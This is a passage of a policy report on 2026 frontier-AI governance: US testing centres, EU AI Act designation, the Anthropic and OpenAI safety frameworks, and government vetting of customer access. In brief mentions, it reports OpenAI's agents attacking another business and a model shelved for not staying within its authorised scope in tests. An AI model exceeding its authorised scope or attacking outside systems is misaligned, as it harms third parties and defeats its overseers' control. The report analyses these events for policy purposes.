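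CAISI also lacks money and stable leadership. AP reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

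The government as a whole can do more than this small budget suggests. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that no company can match the government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cyber defence and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The NSA can test a model's cyber skills without relying on CAISI's few dozen staff. How well it does this is hard to judge, because the people best placed to find its mistakes cannot see its work. CAISI could publish its findings and had experience of testing for dangers besides cyberattacks.

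On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. The administration then renamed CAISI, which was using its new name, CAISSI, by 12 October. The renaming gave the centre no new powers.

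A change in who supervises CAISSI's staff could affect its work more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

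On 8 November, AP reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about this. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and perhaps more funding.

The export control bureau's head could not describe any analysis of his own when Congress questioned him about the June directive, so better contact between testers and decision-makers might have helped. But the NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross about designations, and if they also supervise the testers, they can influence the evidence before they give their advice. Testers would reduce this risk, wherever they worked, if they completed a written finding before the officials met and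 the developer could read it.

The people in charge may change again. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and given it 120 days to report to him on subjects including standards for advanced models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that appointments such as Clayton's push the government to treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

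### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies extra duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

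The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It can include evidence that the model, as an exception, does not pose systemic risks despite the computation used. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of business users. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

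A designated model can stay on the market, but its developer must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 93 the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that does not comply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to training thresholds apply here too. In comments on a draft report for California's government, LawAI, a legal research institute, said that such thresholds can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It recommends continually updating the threshold and the criteria. The EU Act allows such updates, and in the meantime developers can object and the Commission can designate smaller models, which can correct some errors.

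A published computation threshold also lets developers prepare in ways that a secret capability test does not. A developer can estimate before training how much computation a model will use, budget for the legal duties and see whether competitors face the same rule.

### Two models under both procedures

Suppose one company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a large closed model, mostly for translation and customer service, that fails almost every hacking task. Another company uses 4 × 10^24 operations to train a small closed model, partly on a stronger model's answers. This smaller model can reliably turn browser flaws into working attacks. Both companies want to sell their models in Europe and the United States.

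| | Large model, weak cyber skills | Small model, strong cyber skills |
|---|---|---|
| **EU: does the presumption apply?** | Yes, because training used three times the threshold | No, because training used less than half the threshold |
| **EU: what must the developer do first?** | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Nothing under the designation rules |
| **EU: how might the result change?** | The developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk | The Commission designates the model after examining its capabilities |
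| **US: what must the developer do first?** | Nothing; it can volunteer the model | Nothing; it can volunteer the model |
| **US: probable result on the cyber benchmark** | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| **US: what follows?** | No request for early access on cyber grounds | The government may examine the model for up to 30 days before other partners get it |

The large model's developer would need more than poor hacking scores to persuade the Commission, because systemic risk is not limited to cyberattacks. It would have a stronger case if it showed that its model trails the leading ones across many kinds of task, and it would escape the extra duties if the Commission agreed. But the Commission could reasonably reject that argument if the model were excellent at designing toxins. The American cyber benchmark would not measure that ability, although officials might treat the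 danger as one of the "national security risks" that the August framework leaves undefined.

For the small model, the American test is better because it measures the skill that makes the model dangerous and can do so before release. The Commission may learn of the danger only after customers or researchers have used the model. But the American procedure works only if the developer takes part. If the company published the weights instead of selling a closed product, the August framework would reportedly not cover the model. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model, though by then people might have made copies that no one could recall.

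The dispute over Fable 5 was about its classifiers, so neither designation would have settled it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same result from a capability test run without safeguards, or from a count of training operations. The EU's continuing duties would let the Commission examine such safeguards after designating the model, but Executive Order 14409 sets no standard for judging them.

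## How far a company's own risk rating binds

A developer that rates its own model as dangerous has to act on the rating only if its safety framework requires it to, and the developer can rewrite the framework. State laws have begun to require the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies still rate their own models, and federal officials can disregard those ratings.

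### The pause Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. By May 2025 the company had turned this promise into a procedure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set capability thresholds and the safeguards each required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

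If the safeguards for that threshold were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if it could not protect them from theft. It would also stop training any model of similar or greater ability until the company's security met the standard.

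Anthropic kept control of each step. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. In a footnote, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and so endangered the world. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

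Version 2.2 had no rule requiring a pause because of a model's hacking ability. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more study, and committed only to considering measures such as phased release. So even if this version had still applied in spring 2026, it would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills.

A company can be strict with itself and still be free to change its rules. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. The policy it published at the same time extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed and poorer tests. The reason is plausible, and outsiders might never have learned of the lapse if the company had not reported it. But Anthropic could extend its own deadline, which a bank that files its accounts late cannot do.

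### The policy of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company introduced as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026), removed the general duty to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to meet the industry-wide standard but writes that it "cannot commit" to doing so alone.

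An appendix still includes a duty to delay for "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model may have crossed a threshold and neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim measures are ready | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close; or it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk |
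| What it must do | Withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable models | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it matches its competitors' safety |
| What ends the duty early | A change of policy, including under the footnote about careless competitors | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, or no longer has strong evidence about its competitors |
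| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with approval from the board and the Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already impose |

The versions differ most when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause in that situation unless it invoked the footnote, and version 3.0 does not. The situation is likely, since Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

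Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a reasonable argument against a long pause that nobody else joins. But it also applies to almost any promise that would put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors, which weakens the case for governments relying on such promises.

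In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to a silent one, especially one made just before a release. But officials and customers who had counted on the pause lose that protection even if the change is announced openly.

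In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models, weighs their risks against their benefits and admits when a risk is high in absolute terms. In some cases, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The reports and reviews make the company's bad decisions easier to detect, but the reviewers cannot stop a release.

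Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. In February it committed to building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was more useful than a general promise of good safeguards because it was specific enough for the company to fail, but Anthropic chose the goal and ran the comparison itself.

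### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating changed

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this preliminary rating the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company immediately paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on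 the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of its weights.

OpenAI made the rating final on 1 September. Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance.

The rating did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but restricted its most powerful cyber tools. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. Such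 interruptions are a serious drawback for a company that sells agents for long unattended tasks.

The framework constrained OpenAI by making it slow down and add safeguards. A "Critical" rating meant that the company needed stronger protections before release, and OpenAI decided when they were strong enough, though a government official who hears the word might expect a ban.

The effect of the rating is also hard to separate from that of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) links OpenAI's two-week training pause to that incident, which the company discovered only a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had just had to explain why its agents attacked another business, so it had strong reasons to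 be cautious whatever its framework required.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clearer case of a developer giving up a product because of its own evaluation. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour rather than a cyber rating, so the decision is weak evidence that the rating scale itself binds OpenAI.

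Anthropic delayed models even after dropping its pause commitment. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay to the release, whereas the Associated Press reports that the six weeks applied to pretraining, the first stage of training the next model. Anthropic moved that pretraining from November to January.

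Version 3.0 did not obviously require these delays. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it did so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to "formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic can release the models as soon as its executives are satisfied with the classifiers. In these few cases, the wording of a framework poorly predicted how cautious the company behind it would be.

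### How state laws turn a framework into a duty

Courts can do little to enforce a purely voluntary framework. Members of the public have no contract with the developer, so they cannot sue to enforce the framework when they dislike a release. Customers or investors might sue over false claims about safety, and Anthropic became more exposed to such suits when it listed its shares on 19 November. These plaintiffs would still have to show that the company had misled them, which is difficult when it has openly reserved the right to change its framework.

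California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Anthropic or OpenAI promises in its framework to use a certain safeguard at a certain level of capability and then doesn't use it, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty.

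New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could then have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to release, regardless of the developer's own rating. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

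| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must disclose** | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk | Its framework and safety information about its models | A framework and a report on each covered model, which go to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only summaries |
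| **Must it follow its framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code; others must show that they meet the Act's duties in another way |
| **Who checks?** | No compulsory outside audit; the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | No compulsory outside audit; a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
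| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| **Can the authority substitute its own rating?** | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law treats Illinois's SB 315 as part of the same emerging consensus and says it shares core requirements with the other two. Khan is less confident that the existing rules fit together, because the voluntary commitments, the EU code and the state laws use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. She says combining them into one federal framework would take substantial work.

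Under the American laws, a state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules or lying about them, but it can't change a model's rating from "High" to "Critical". A developer with a lenient framework could therefore lawfully sell a dangerous model, as long as the framework covered the required subjects and the developer followed it. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a business that has just raised $81 billion from new shareholders, though a public finding that it broke its safety promises might matter to it.

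The developer can still change the promises in its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a safeguard and claim to still apply it. But it doesn't need the state's permission to lower its standard. A developer that expects to miss a commitment could revise the framework before the release and stay within the law.

A company may also decide which of its documents the law covers. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". So if Anthropic broke a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California would have difficulty treating this as a violation. On cyberattacks, though, the state can enforce more than it could if the law covered the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because the Frontier Compliance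 Framework covers them and the voluntary policy has no threshold for them. Officials can find what Anthropic must do about the next model like Mythos in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Compulsory audits would be of limited help. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but Khan objects that the audit would test only whether a company complied with its own framework. The company would still write the framework and the public reports, and decide what to leave out as confidential. She suggests filing unredacted copies of these reports with a regulator, who could check that the public versions were fair. The regulator could then discover that a rating rested on thin evidence, but it would need a further power to act on the rating.

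The European Union can overrule a developer's own risk rating. Developers that sign the Code of Practice set their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, much as they do in the United States. But the code is a way of complying with the AI Act, which lets the Commission run its own evaluation of a model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Amodei has proposed something similar for the United States. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that new legislation could let CAISSI, the government's testing centre, determine when a pause in training is warranted.

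### What weight officials should give a rating

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the export control rules that Lutnick cited in June require officials to defer to a developer's assessment. Officials use their own classified benchmark under the order, while the export rules have them consider whether a product might reach a foreign military-intelligence user, which a rating of the model's abilities only partly answers. They could restrict a model that its developer considers safe or decline to designate one that OpenAI has rated "Critical".

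Officials would still be foolish to ignore the rating, because the developer has run more tests on the model than anyone else. How much the rating should count depends partly on whether the company gains from it. A developer that calls its own model dangerous probably means it, because doing so invites delays, costs and official attention, but it has an interest in calling the model safe.

A developer's "dangerous" rating can be much stronger evidence than its "safe" rating. Suppose, for illustration, that developers rate 60 out of every 100 dangerous models as dangerous, and also 5 out of every 100 harmless ones. A "dangerous" rating is then 12 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, which is strong evidence. The other 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones are rated "safe". That rating is only about 2.4 times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones,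 so an official who relied on it alone would often be wrong.

A company could also rate its model as high-risk to advertise it, as some observers suspected with Mythos Preview. Officials can give this motive less weight when outsiders reproduce the result or when the company accepts a loss, as OpenAI did by restricting Astra's cyber tools.

Even an honest rating may be imprecise. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Officials should treat such a rating as an expert's opinion and ask for the reasoning. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators "employee-like access", and they could make its ratings more credible if they publish their disagreements.

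A rating may also describe the model rather than the product on sale. OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, so an official who cited it as grounds for a recall would have to show separately that the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's November statement was about safeguards, and it went against the company's commercial interest. It would be strong evidence for keeping the delayed models off general sale while the classifiers remain unchanged. If Anthropic announces in January that the classifiers now meet its standard, that will deserve less trust than the November statement, and officials would have good reason to ask for the test results.

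## Who chooses which customers get access

A developer that withholds a dangerous model from general release usually still gives some customers access. Until spring 2026, American developers chose those customers themselves. By the end of June, government officials had objected to one of Anthropic's customer lists and written another.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to these partners and the more than 40 other organisations in the programme.

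On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted to add industries largely absent from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Many of the new members were vendors whose software organisations around the world depend on. Anthropic looked for partners for whom a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

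Security companies apply to OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, by filling in a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. CyberScoop also mentions identity verification requirements. ITPro reported that companies that joined the partner programme in June could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a tier for security work, into the products they sell, while the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber stayed in limited release.

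Anthropic and OpenAI each made the final decision about who got access under their own programmes. Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do, whereas OpenAI chose applicants by what they would do with the model. Anthropic's test favours a water company with old software, while OpenAI's favours a security firm that protects a hundred water companies.

### The objection to more Mythos users

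The administration objected to wider Mythos access that spring. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit roughly 70 more organisations, for a total of 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an anonymous administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg the same night. Anthropic did not deny it.

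The reasons are less certain, but the Journal's unnamed sources cited security and computing power. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. They feared new users would slow the model down for the government, including the NSA, which was already using it. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about adding more parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

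The security concern had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson describe how a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and every extra partner is another organisation from which someone could steal access. In its concern about computing power, however, the government was acting as a customer that wanted faster service, and it would have had the same reason to object if all 70 newcomers had been trustworthy.

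Officials apparently delayed the expansion but did not reduce it. Five weeks after the Journal's report, Anthropic gave access to about twice as many organisations as it had planned. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved 111 organisations, which suggests that officials reviewed the names, though it is unclear how those 111 relate to the 150 that Anthropic announced.

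### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly in late June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the release would be limited at the government's request, The Information reported. The same day, he discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

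A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results give this some support. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and used about a third as much output text. OpenAI still rated Sol below its "Critical" cyber level. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete exploit by itself. Officials could accept that rating and still want a delay, because they were comparing the model with Mythos, not with OpenAI's scale.

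The preview began on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access and that OpenAI did not disclose who they were. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Axios and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describe the partners as government-approved. Merely sharing the names would have given officials a chance to object, whereas an approval requirement would have prevented OpenAI from admitting a customer until they answered. OpenAI knows which account is accurate, but it also had reason to choose the milder wording because it was presenting the arrangement as cooperation.

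Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. But it accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials did so after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

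### What refusal might have cost OpenAI

OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had no choice but to take its models offline. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive, and none of these accounts mentions a threat. This is fair evidence that OpenAI would have cooperated to some extent anyway. In May, though, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) explained that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", and by late June they had seen the government take such a step against Anthropic.

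If OpenAI had refused and launched openly on 26 June, Lutnick could have sent it a letter that evening like the one Anthropic received. Without a reliable way to check nationality, OpenAI would probably have had to withdraw GPT-5.6 from everyone, including customers who had just begun to build on it. It could have gone to court, perhaps with good arguments, but the suspension of Fable 5 ended before a judge ruled on anything. Anthropic's customers lost access to that model for 19 days, while OpenAI's waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and never had a working product taken away.

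Altman could not know these figures in advance. On 26 June, Fable 5 was still off sale with no return date, so the precedent he had was an open-ended ban. A company in that position would have needed to be very sure of its legal case to refuse.

The preview therefore looks like an override in effect, since a government request displaced the launch OpenAI had planned. Legally, though, OpenAI itself decided to make other customers wait, which made the decision harder to challenge than the directive. Legion LegalTech could sue over Lutnick's letter, but a business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no government order to show a court.

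### The July report on partner lists

On Friday 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would in future need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and Quartz (2026) relayed CNBC's report and add no further evidence.

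In the same report, The Next Web says a White House official denied giving "approvals for AI releases" and called the companies' participation voluntary. This does not quite answer the claim, which was about customers. Officials could let the developer choose a release date and still insist on seeing the list of customers. The denial also fits poorly with Lutnick's statement in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

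One of CNBC's two sources said that the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced three days earlier. Officials had described a much narrower purpose, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). AI companies, banks and utilities would use the platform to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice, confirm the flaws they found and fix the worst ones first. *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 ‘골드이글’ 출범*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that draws on Bloomberg, adds that developers may voluntarily submit models to the platform for assessment. That brings Gold Eagle closer to decisions about releases, though assessing a model does not involve choosing its customers.

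Officials had by then taken part in choosing several sets of users:

| List | Size | Role of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing at its launch in April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 others | None reported |
| Glasswing expansion planned in April | About 70 more | Objected |
| Glasswing expansion of 2 June | About 150 more | Worked with Anthropic beforehand, and reportedly approved 111 organisations around this time |
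| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | About 20 | Asked for the limit and learned the names; some accounts say they approved them |
| First users of Mythos 5 after the suspension, 26 June | More than 100 | Lutnick listed them in an annex to his letter and could change the list |

Later evidence further supports CNBC's central claim. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models, and says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Executive Order 14409 also has the government and the developer choose such partners together.

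The denial has some support too. In August OpenAI was still supplying its own programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, but that does not show whether officials had approved the recipients. Nothing published since has confirmed that Gold Eagle approves customers. Officials have clearly had a say in who gets the strongest models, but the only evidence that every Glasswing and Daybreak partner needs their permission still comes from CNBC's two sources.

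### What screening by nationality demands

The June directive sorted customers by nationality instead of naming them, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone, PBS reported. To obey such an order and stay in business, a developer would have to build several things it now lacks.

The developer would need proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user, because an ordinary identity check confirms a person's name and may not establish either one. A user's status can also change, so the developer would have to store the documents securely and check them again.

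The employer would have to apply the same rule to its staff. A bank with a security team in three countries would have to split the team or deny the whole team access to the model. The developer would face the same choice with its own foreign researchers.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview both directly and through the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A reseller often knows who pays for an account without knowing who types the requests. Security firms in OpenAI's partner programme build the model into their own products, so a request may come from someone who works for a partner's customer. OpenAI could require each company in this chain to check its users, but it would have to rely on the results they report.

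Approving whole organisations is much easier, and Lutnick switched to it on 26 June when he let the listed organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5. Officials then had to judge about a hundred employers instead of each of their employees. But each employer has to control its own accounts, and the forum group's access to Mythos in April shows that this control can fail even with a short list of reputable partners.

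Nationality is also a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. A hostile intelligence service can use an American's stolen account, and most foreign programmers want to fix their code. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include reviews of an account's activity across several conversations, which can help distinguish a persistent attacker from someone doing legitimate security work. These reviews can miss a careful attacker, but they examine how the account is used, which a nationality check does not.

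### Allies that relied on the models

The Glasswing expansion of 2 June reached organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and other countries friendly to the United States, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites a Financial Times list. Ten days later the directive barred citizens of all these countries from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with no exception for allied governments.

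The practical loss was smaller than this suggests. The directive did not name Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had offered the new partners, and Anthropic kept its other models available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. But allies learned that the US government could end their access in an evening, and the list of 26 June gave American organisations priority for Mythos 5, while foreign partners had to wait until the controls ended on 30 June.

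RUSI expects this to strengthen calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning models that a country controls itself. It points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a British consortium, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a fully sovereign frontier model. The directive can't have caused these projects, because projects this large take far longer than a fortnight to prepare, but it gave their supporters a vivid example.

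Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in November that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a summary of an Australian newspaper report, also quotes David Wroe of the organisation Good Ancestors, who wants Australia to be first in line for access but understands why American companies and officials are careful.

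Their caution has a downside for Americans too. Many Glasswing partners maintain software that organisations elsewhere rely on. If a German company writes the program that runs an American hospital's equipment, barring the company's engineers from the model leaves the hospital exposed to flaws they could have used it to find. A rule that admitted allied vendors of critical software would protect Americans better than one based on nationality, but officials would have to decide which vendors qualify. Axios reported in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the administration's framework. In October, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) still listed access for organisations outside the United States among the questions that American policy had raised.

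### Should officials pick the customers?

Officials know things about infrastructure that a developer does not, which could lead them to choose different customers. They may know that one regional utility supplies a military base, or that a foreign agency is already inside a telephone company's network. Anthropic's launch partners in April included large technology and security companies and one bank, and the company said this first group underrepresented power, water and healthcare. An official responsible for critical infrastructure might have started with those industries.

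However, Anthropic closed the gap within two months, and the administration opposed the company's first attempt to add more organisations. Officials' knowledge is useful only if they use it to give defenders access as well as to exclude suspicious companies.

Developers also have favourites, and unlike officials, they have business deals to protect. Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all Glasswing launch partners, had recently signed deals that would give Anthropic more computing capacity. Their software is important enough to justify their places, but an outsider could not tell whether a competitor less useful to Anthropic would have had to wait.

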